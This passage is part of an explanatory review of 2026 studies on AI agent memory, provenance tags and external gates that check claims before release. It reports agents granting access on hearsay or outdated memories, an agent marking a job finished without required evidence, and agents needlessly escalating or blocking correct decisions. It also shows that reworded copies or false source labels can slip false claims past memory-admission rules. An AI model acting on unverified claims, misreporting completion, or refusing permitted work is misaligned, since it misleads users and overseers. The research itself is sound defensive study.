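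Some hedges also had little effect in the access task. "Alice is reportedly an admin" led four models to grant access wrongly at the full rate of 0.81, and Llama at a rate of 0.68. Kwon read the explanations that three models gave for these decisions. GPT-4o mini and Llama never treated "reportedly" as a reason for doubt. Claude Sonnet raised the problem in 18 of 19 cases but granted access anyway. GPT-5.4, a stronger model, granted access wrongly only 5% of the time across three hearsay phrases, so this weakness may shrink as models improve. However, the smaller GPT-5.4 mini still did so 41% of the time.

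### When a stored fact goes out of date

Stored claims can cause harm even when no one lies. In another test, Kwon wrote conversations in which Alice really was promoted to admin and later lost the role. When the conversation mentioned the loss, both Mem0 and LangMem recorded it, and the agent wrongly granted none of 16 requests. When the loss happened outside the conversation, the old fact stayed in the store, and the agent wrongly granted 69% of requests with Mem0 and 75% with LangMem.

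Consolidation only partly explains the error. A verbatim store, which Kwon didn't test here, would also have held the old remark and no correction. Kwon writes that the stored fact carries no trace of its age, but Mem0's record did include a date, "around June 19, 2026". LangMem's record used "last week", which becomes misleading after a few weeks. Only newer information could have exposed the error, as with the benefits agency's old page.

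A correction may not help if the memory has dropped the information behind a conclusion. Kwon (2026), in *Reclaim Evaluation*, gives the example of an order for 7 notebooks at $4 and 9 pens at $2. A model wrongly accepts that the pens cost $27 and records a total of $55. Someone later points out that the cost of the pens is wrong but doesn't give the right figure. The model can work out the correct total, $28 + $18 = $46, if the memory kept the quantities and prices, but not if it kept only "the total is $55".

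Four of the eight models in that study then tended to repeat the wrong total, but declined to answer when their memory was empty. The others declined in both cases, but when the software required them to enter a number, they entered the wrong total 72% to 100% of the time, and never did so with an empty memory. Telling a model to store the inputs instead of the conclusion made 49% to 88% of the errors fixable. This works best when the inputs are short, as they are here.

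### Labels, warnings and second records

The simplest remedy is to tag a doubtful memory as unverified. The table shows how this worked in Kwon's access task. The last column covers a separate test in which the memory was correct, so the agent should have made a decision.

| Model | Wrong grants, no tag | Wrong grants, "unverified" tag | Needless escalations with the tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77% | 18% | 42% |
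| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77% | 33% | 74% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 77% | 71% | 19% |
| GPT-4o mini | 77% | 77% | 14% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 77% | 77% | 0% |

The tag had no effect on two models' wrong grants and little effect on a third's. The two Claude models heeded it, but they also became reluctant to act on correct memories. Yet in the test of seven wordings, "recorded but never verified" had stopped nearly all wrong grants. Kwon's explanation is that agents ignore a tag beside a confident statement but respond to doubt within the statement itself. This is plausible, but the wordings also differed in other ways.

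Kwon then told the agents that the memory was unreliable and that they should escalate any decision that depended on it. Wrong grants fell to zero on every model, but only because the agents escalated every request. Every decision depended on the memory, so they escalated even when it was correct.

A second record worked much better. When Kwon gave three models an identity directory that listed Alice's real clearance, all three decided every request correctly without escalating. But the directory was correct by design, and the prompt called it authoritative and told the agents to check the memory against it. An agent that defers to the directory would presumably follow an outdated one too. The directory also must not trace back to the same source as the mistaken remark.

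Despite its perfect score, the verbatim store only partly prevented wrong grants. Without a tag, it stopped Claude Sonnet from granting wrongly, but the other four models granted as often as they did with Mem0's rewritten facts. With the tag, wrong grants averaged 17% for the verbatim store, 38% for Mem0 and 37% for LangMem.

Kwon had more success changing the extraction step. Adding an instruction to keep any hedge or attribution reduced wrong grants based on hearsay from 45% to 10%, and agents still acted on statements that had been firm from the start. The instruction can't protect against confident lies, which have no hedge to keep. It may also work less well elsewhere. When Belem and colleagues told models to preserve both meaning and certainty, about 40% of the rewrites still changed how certain a claim sounded, though the changes were no longer mostly towards greater certainty.

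All of these tests are small, and Kwon constructed the scenarios. The models ran at temperature 0, a setting that removes most of the randomness from their output, so the percentages describe these particular requests and are weak evidence of how often agents fail in general. A check of the main comparison at temperature 0.7 gave similar results. Most of the models are also old by the standards of late 2026. Few sensible organisations would let an agent grant access based on one remembered remark, although agents may well rely on a single memory for smaller decisions.

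### Which wordings survive compression

A hedge can influence an agent only if it is still there when the agent reads the memory. Kwon (2026), in *Explicit, Not Longer*, compared how well two ways of writing a hedge survive compression. Each of 60 claims was written with its source and degree of certainty either in brackets after the claim or in labelled fields, such as "CERTAINTY: rumor", with the same content in both versions. A model then compressed eight notes, including the claim, into 25 or 12 words. The same model, shown only the compressed text and the claim to look up, judged whether any doubt about the claim remained. Labelled fields kept the doubt more often. Each model graded its own work, but labelled fields also did better when scored by a program that uses no language model.

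| Compressing model | Doubt survived, brackets | Doubt survived, labelled fields |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.4% | 30.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40.8% | 56.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, 60 new claims | 13.1% | 28.6% |

Kwon published the prediction and the decision rule for the third row's experiment before running it, which makes a chance result or a convenient choice of examples less likely. Further tests suggest that the benefit comes from the labels rather than the extra length. Writing the doubt in full sentences worked about as well as using the fields. The fields did badly when two sources disagreed, because each record had room for only one source.

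Haiku still dropped most doubts, even with labelled fields. The space limits were severe, and the effect was small when the model had more room. The experiment also tested only whether a reader could recover the doubt, not whether an agent would act on it. A field marked "rumor" beside a claim stated as fact resembles the "unverified" tag that several agents had ignored. The format that best preserves doubts may therefore not be the one that changes decisions most, so a developer would need to test for both.

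### Claims passed along a chain of agents

Doubt can also disappear when one agent hands its work to another. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) points out that an agent may be weighing several possible answers, but the next agent's input has room for only one. According to *LProp* (2026), later steps may then treat a tentative judgement as a reliable premise.

Cao and Dou (2026), in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tested whether attaching provenance to a claim helps. They took claims that the available evidence neither supported nor contradicted and passed each through a chain of five agents, each summarising it for the next. Some chains passed on only text. In others, each agent received and returned a record with the claim, its support status, source, evidence and history. The agents used small open models with 4 to 8 billion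 parameters. The table compares the final version of each claim with the original.

| Final version | One model, text only | One model, with record | Five models, text only | Five models, with record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | 62.7% | 97.0% | 31.3% | 95.7% |
| Added information | 14.7% | 0.5% | 28.9% | 0.7% |
| Contradicts the original | 11.4% | 1.6% | 20.7% | 2.1% |

The difference is large, but it may not come from the provenance. The agents with records had a separate field for the claim and could copy it, while the others wrote a free summary. Testing a chain that used the same format without the source and support status would show how much the provenance contributed. Cao and Dou leave testing individual components to future work.

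The records mostly survived too. In the chain of five models, 99.9% of the last agent's records matched what it had received, but only 64.6% of the fourth agent's did. Each check compares an agent's output only with its own input, so the 99.9% figure doesn't show that the original record reached the end intact.

An unsupported claim is still unsupported when it arrives word for word. The framework does not check or block claims, and no agent in the experiment had to make a decision based on one. The last agent could receive a claim marked as unsupported and act on it anyway, as several of Kwon's agents did with memories tagged "unverified". One advantage of a labelled field over a hedge in a sentence is that ordinary software can read it. A program outside the model can hold back any claim with the wrong status, even if the label would not have affected the model's behaviour.

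## Tests of rules that combine several checks

A program that holds back claims with the wrong status can check other conditions too. The one that He and Yu propose releases a claim only if five conditions hold at once:

release = match AND support AND current AND qualified AND permitted

- **Match:** the claim has the same content as a record that the agent has admitted to its store.
- **Support:** the evidence behind the record meets a written policy, such as two sources with no shared root.
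- **Current:** the record applies at the time of the answer.
- **Qualified:** the wording includes any attribution, date or doubt that the policy requires.
- **Permitted:** this recipient may receive the information for this purpose.

Enforcing such a rule outside the model is called joint policy enforcement. An agent that shows a link, states 95% confidence and reviews its own draft enforces none of these conditions, because the user receives the claim regardless of what the link leads to or how low the score is. A developer could block claims below 90% confidence, but the outdated benefits limit, stated with 95% confidence, would still get through. Because the conditions are joined by AND, a strong result on one can't make up for a failure on another, as it could in a weighted sum. For example, the agent may not send a medical record to the wrong person, however well supported the record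 is.

### How the gate works

Suppose Dana has an AI assistant, and in June a colleague who is booking a trip asks it about her preferences. He and Yu's gate would handle the answer as follows:

1. The software selects the records that this colleague may see for this purpose, and the model writes a draft: "Dana prefers aisle seats and has approved a hotel budget of $200 a night."
2. A program splits the draft into claims and turns each one into a structured query.
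3. Another program looks up each query and returns "supported", "unknown" or "unavailable", which means that a record the answer depends on has been lost, sealed or erased. It can add flags for records that conflict, are out of date or are off limits to this recipient.
4. The gate checks all the conditions for each claim.
5. If a claim fails, the gate blocks the draft. It can give the model a reason that is safe to disclose and ask for a revision, which goes back to step 2.

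The claim about the seat preference passes if two unrelated records confirm it. The second claim fails if Dana's approval of the budget expired on 31 May, but the model could then tell the colleague that the approval ran until that date.

The gate also checks whether the store has changed since the model started writing. If Dana corrects her seat preference in the meantime, the software must check the draft against the new version or, if the policy allows, state what time the answer refers to.

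He and Yu prove that every released answer satisfies the rule if the program finds every claim in the draft, each check works correctly and no message bypasses the gate. The conclusion follows almost directly from these assumptions. The proof is useful for showing a developer what has to work, but experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

### A test with 24 written cases

He and Yu tested their rule on 24 cases they had written themselves. In 19 of them, the agent should not make the proposed claim without qualification. These include a permission that has expired, a claim whose records all go back to one conversation, payroll information requested for the wrong purpose, and a preference that the user has since corrected. In the other five, the claim is legitimate.

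| Release rule | Unsafe claims released without qualification | Legitimate claims released |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 19 of 19 | 5 of 5 |
| Source tags | 18 of 19 | 5 of 5 |
| Full gate | 0 of 19 | 5 of 5 |

The full gate blocked 17 of the unsafe claims. In the other two cases, current records gave conflicting locations, and the gate released only a statement that they conflicted.

The perfect score shows that the program follows the rule on these cases, but not how well an agent with such a gate would work, because each case reaches the program as structured data. The data already include where the evidence came from, when it expires and who may see it, so the gate can reject an expired permission by comparing two dates. He and Yu also wrote down the right decision in advance. The test didn't require a language model to write a draft or a program to find the claims in ordinary prose.

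Finding the claims may be the hardest part. For example, "Dana has stopped flying business class" implies that Dana used to fly business class. According to He and Yu, such presuppositions are a weakness of extraction from free text. If the extraction program misses the implied claim, the gate never checks it.

The comparison also uses weak baselines. A rule with no checks releases everything by design, and source tags record no expiry dates or shared roots. A stronger test would remove one condition at a time, or add only an expiry date to the source tags, to measure how much each condition contributes. He and Yu plan tests of this kind with working agents. They also write that their approach would be refuted if a simpler rule were equally safe and useful with less delay.

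### A rule that worked only on its author's cases

*Correct Is Not Governed* (Salas, 2026) gives a reason for caution about tests that a rule's author writes. It describes Matrix, a program that controls office workflows carried out by AI agents. Matrix controls which decisions an agent may act on and when the agent may mark a task as finished, whereas He and Yu control what an agent tells people. Matrix also records which tasks depend on which policies, so a policy change reopens only the affected work.

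One of its rules checks whether a set of policy documents contains every required type of authority. If one is missing, the agent has to refer the case to someone else. In 12 runs with missing documents, the language model Phi-4 never referred the case on its own, while the rule triggered a referral every time. The rule also raised no false alarms in 120 runs with complete sets.

Salas then had separate AI agents write 30 new sets of documents, and had other agents that had not seen the rule judge whether each set was complete. The rule blocked all 23 incomplete sets, but also all seven complete ones. After an attempted fix, it still blocked 17 of 20 complete sets in a larger collection. The reviewers were also AI agents, so some of their judgements may be wrong, but these results differ sharply from those of the earlier 120 runs. The result reported by He and Yu, five legitimate claims out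 of five, could be just as fragile.

The workflow tests also show why an agent's evidence is worth checking even when it chooses the right action. On five scenarios with three runs each, an agent that retrieved documents and answered directly chose the expected action in all 15 runs, but in six it cited a document that did not apply, such as an exception for internal tools in a case about a harmless change of theme. One version of Matrix, which looked up policies only when the model signalled a need, made no such errors. Another version, which looked them up every time, relied on an irrelevant exception in two runs. Both versions use a language model to decide which documents apply, so the surrounding program can accurately record a wrong decision.

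### Rules for admitting claims to shared memory

*A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger experiment, the Correlated Promotion Benchmark, which tested gates with working models. These gates control what a team of agents may store rather than what an agent may tell a user, but distinguishing good evidence from repetition is difficult in both cases.

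In each scenario, six agents work for six rounds. They receive short fictional documents, read the team's shared memory and propose claims to add to it. For example, one agent reads that a county board has appointed Petra Kyle as its head, while another reads that it has appointed Maro Dain. Two rounds later, an official register confirms Kyle's appointment. A policy determines whether to admit each claim, ask for more evidence, keep the claim private or abstain. At the end, another agent answers a question using only the shared memory.

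The researchers ran eight policies in 100 scenarios for each of four model families: Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.1-8B and Claude Opus 5. The table gives the range across the four families. The second column covers only scenarios that contained a right answer.

| Policy | Final agent gave the false answer | Final agent gave the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Admit nothing | 0% | 0% |
| Admit everything | 32–47% | 65–77% |
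| Majority vote of cited sources | 34–45% | 62–77% |
| Language model as judge | 19–45% | 40–78% |
| Three policies that discount copies | 11–18% | 13–17% |
| Source-type rule | 6–9% | 58–65% |

The source-type rule did best overall. It combines three checks, admitting a claim only if its support is recent, comes from a source labelled as authoritative and is not contradicted. Li and colleagues report 6–9% for this rule and 22–47% for the other policies that still answered. With Claude Opus 5 as judge, the figure was 19%, just below that range, but the final agent gave the right answer in only 40% of the scenarios that had one.

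The rule offered protection, but it lowered the share of right answers by 2 to 19 percentage points, depending on the model, compared with admitting everything. In one type of scenario, the final agent never gave the right answer under this rule.

Policies that discounted copies rejected far more true claims. The three that did so admitted only 5% to 13% of the true claims they received, along with 12% to 33% of the false ones. They admitted true claims only in scenarios that gave an agent two independently worded sources in the same round. Many true claims have just one source at first, and a rule that requires two will reject them.

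These policies were also easy to get around. They rejected the second source every time when it was an exact copy of a false claim, but when the copy was reworded, the final agent gave the false answer in 65–72% of cases. The source-type rule rejected the reworded copy when it was labelled "web text", but when it was labelled a register document, the final agent gave the false answer in 70% of cases. The rule cannot check the declared type, so anyone who controls the label can get a false claim past it.

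In a separate test with two model families, researchers told a policy exactly which sources were copies, but it still failed to separate true claims from false ones. It rejected every copied claim, true or false. Among claims with an independent second source, it admitted 95% of the false ones and 90% of the true ones. As the earlier arguments about source roots imply, a claim can have separate origins and still be false.

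The benchmark also shows why it matters which claims are admitted to memory. When the memory held one uncontradicted false claim, the final agent repeated it in 97–99% of 553 tests. When the memory also held a true claim that contradicted it, the agent gave only the false answer in 15% of 160 tests and both answers in another 29%. The second record helped, as it did in Kwon's access experiment, but the researchers could measure this in only one type of scenario.

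### A confidence threshold as the gate

In the second half of the benchmark, policies judge fixed collections of evidence instead of controlling a running team. Only this half included a policy that admits claims above a confidence threshold. Li and colleagues based the threshold on a stand-in for confidence, which needed information that the live scenarios did not supply.

The results don't include a separate accuracy score for the threshold on an agent's stated confidence. Simple hand-written rules of this kind did poorly, and the best one chose the expected action in 36.8% of 400 test cases. Two small statistical models trained on the same kind of evidence reached 64.5% and 65.3%, so the evidence contained useful patterns that the hand-written rules missed. But the expected action comes from a formula that requires two independent sources, so these percentages measure agreement with that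 formula, not how well a confidence threshold would keep false claims from users.

### Claims credited to the wrong tool

A claim can have good evidence and still name the wrong source. *ProvenanceGuard* (Alvarez, Rajan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a medical agent that writes, "According to the patient's chart, empagliflozin reduced a mortality endpoint." The finding comes from a published trial and isn't in the chart. A checker that pools all the documents will find support for it and pass the sentence.

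The system checks the source separately. It keeps each tool's output apart, splits the answer into claims and finds the output most similar to each claim. A language model trained to compare two texts then checks whether that output supports the claim, and other measures check details such as numbers and dates. The system also compares the supporting source with the one the answer names. If any claim fails, the system blocks the whole answer.

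To test the check on named sources, Alvarez and colleagues swapped the source in 50 answers, for instance by crediting a fact from a patient's record to the medical literature. The system caught all 50. Each answer contained one undisguised swap, so the result doesn't show how well the system would catch subtle ones. The study also doesn't show how common such errors are, because its ordinary conversations gave little opportunity for them.

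On a harder set of 263 claims with many similar sources, the system picked the right source about half the time. It got both the source and its relation to the claim right in 22.9% of cases. This fell to 12.7% for claims where another patient's chart covered the same topic. The system could still block most unsupported claims, because it can detect that the source it picked gives no support even if it picked the wrong one. But a rule that traces a claim to its source roots needs the system to pick the right source.

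### Rules in the prompt and rules outside the model

Instead of building a gate, a developer could write the rule into the model's instructions. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*. They wrote 450 tasks in which an agent has to choose a tool and fill in its settings, such as the recipient of an email. The prompt also contained a competing suggestion from a source marked as untrusted. The table shows how often the agent chose the wrong tool or setting, with and without an explicit rule about which sources have authority.

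| Model | No rule | Rule in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 20.8% | 2.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.7% | 7.4% |
| Qwen3 30B | 7.6% | 6.0% |
| Qwen3 4B | 5.1% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 27.2% | 28.1% |
| All five | 14.9% | 9.5% |

The rule nearly solved the problem for one model and had no effect on another. It also seems to have worked partly by making the models more careful in general. Errors fell from 15.9% to 12.2% even when the competing suggestion came from a source marked as trusted, so more than half of the improvement occurred whether or not the source had authority. Changing only the source's label altered 5.1% of choices without the rule and 5.4% with it, so the models did not become much more sensitive to where a suggestion came from.

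In another part of the study, a user had authorised two bags for a flight, but an old preference listed four. Qwen3 4B correctly chose two. It chose four when the researchers removed the current authorisation, and two again when they also removed the old preference. A correct choice can therefore hide a model's dependence on information it should not use. A program that removes the old preference before the model runs avoids that risk, but it also has to recognise which preference is old.

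*What to Admit and How to Present* (Liu and Ding, 2026) compared leaving memories out of a prompt with changing how the prompt presents them. In one set of 300 questions, a stored memory contradicted the evidence given with each question. The memory misled the model in 91.7% of cases when the prompt included all memories unchanged, and in none when it included no memories. Two filters that also sorted memories under instructions for how to use them lowered the rate only to 82–85%, and other ways of presenting the filtered memories did no better.

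The filters had evidently let many of the conflicting memories through, so the result doesn't show that all filtering is useless. A more direct comparison kept the presentation the same but selected memories more strictly, which reduced their use in unrelated topics by a further 17.5 percentage points. Changing the presentation of the same memories made no reliable difference. But leaving memories out also loses useful ones. With the two filters, the model failed to use an appropriate preference 5 to 8 percentage points more often.

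Asking the model to check itself has the same weakness as a rule in the prompt, because the model still decides whether to act on the result. In a test by Salas, Phi-4 planned the steps for approving a new supplier and then reviewed its plan. The reviewed plan was correct in all three runs. But Salas had left out the evidence for one completed step, a data-processing agreement, and the agent still marked the whole job as finished. The program Matrix kept the step open until a valid document arrived. Three runs of one staged case are too few to estimate a failure rate, but they show that a program can withhold approval where a self-review did not.

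### What a gate has to observe

A gate that enforces a rule outside the model can block an action, but it may still lack the information it needs. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (Alglave and Cousot, 2026) studies this problem formally, using the example of an agent that helps a woman called Oma renew her passport. The agent checks her draft application and records that it is ready. Oma then edits a required field. The record of the successful check is still in the agent's context, but it applies to the earlier draft.

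One combined rule lets the agent act only if the claim is reliable, its evidence is current, someone with authority has approved the action, and the proposed change is acceptable. If the application is edited after a check, a gate that detects the edit will require a new check. The old result alone doesn't show whether the application is still ready.

Alglave and Cousot prove a general version of this point. A gate that never accepts a bad case can accept a given input only if every situation that could produce that input is acceptable. Such a gate can also accept every good case only if no acceptable situation produces the same input as an unacceptable one.

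A gate that has only the benefits agency's old page to check must either release the figure and sometimes be wrong, or withhold it even when it is right. Adding conditions to the rule would not help unless the gate also had other evidence to check.

He and Yu's gate checks dates, but it reads them from the stored record. If nobody recorded when the limit would expire, the old figure may count as current indefinitely. Alglave and Cousot's guarantee has a similar gap, because the developer supplies the list of possible situations. If the list omits an unannounced change to the page, the gate may accept a figure it should reject.

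### Mistakes, delay and lost answers

A gate can block good claims too. Suppose five independent checks each pass 95% of good claims. The share that passes all five is

0.95⁵ = 0.77

so the gate blocks nearly a quarter of good claims, although each check looks accurate. For the gate to pass 95% overall, each check would have to pass about 99%.

The share of good claims that pass all five checks depends on how the checks' errors overlap. It is 95% if all five wrongly reject the same difficult claims, and 75% if no two ever wrongly reject the same claim. The length of the answer matters more. If the errors were independent, a rule that blocks the whole answer when any claim fails would release only about 8% of answers with ten good claims. Removing only the failed claims avoids most of this loss.

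On Alvarez and colleagues' main test set, the system blocked 138 of the 139 claims it should have blocked, but it also blocked 67 of the 222 good ones (30%). A simpler checker that ignores sources separated good claims from bad almost as well, so checking the source is not the main reason the system blocked so many good claims.

In the full set of 281 conversations, the system blocked 173 answers and then tried to repair them. All 173 passed a second check, but in 144 cases the repair ended by replacing the remaining unverified content with a cautious statement that made no factual claim. This is safe, but it may leave the user without an answer. The same system judged the repairs, so any error it cannot detect could survive both checks.

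Splitting an answer into claims adds errors. On the harder test set, Alvarez and colleagues' program produced 382 claims, compared with 263 in a reference list. It found 93.5% of the reference claims, so about one in fifteen would have escaped the check. When a claim contained a number, date or similar detail, the program preserved it exactly only 56% of the time. A claim that passes the gate may therefore differ slightly from the one the user reads. A stronger language model would probably split answers more accurately but take longer.

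The delay itself may be acceptable. Alvarez and colleagues' system took about half a second on average to check and repair an answer, using small models on a local computer. In Salas's citation test, the two versions of Matrix needed 20% and 37% more model calls than the direct agent. Neither result includes the time to search for new evidence.

Whether a strict rule is worth the needless refusals depends on the claim. For a restaurant tip, a needless refusal and a wrong answer both do little harm. For a drug dose, a developer might accept many needless refusals to prevent one error, if the user can quickly reach a pharmacist. Strict rules therefore make sense for the claims that could do the most harm, and lighter rules for the rest.

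### Commercial use

It is unclear whether any commercial agent enforces such a rule on what it tells users. Mem0, the only commercial memory product in these experiments, does not include one by default. In Li and colleagues' benchmark, its standard process merged duplicates but kept false claims about as often as a store that admitted everything. When the researchers applied the source-type rule before that process, false answers fell to 6–9%.

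ProvenanceGuard comes from a company, Multiverse Computing, but its published results come from recorded test conversations rather than a service in use. Other companies may run similar checks without publishing them. Published tests so far cover separate parts of the idea, and none measures a working agent that enforces all five conditions on its answers to real users.
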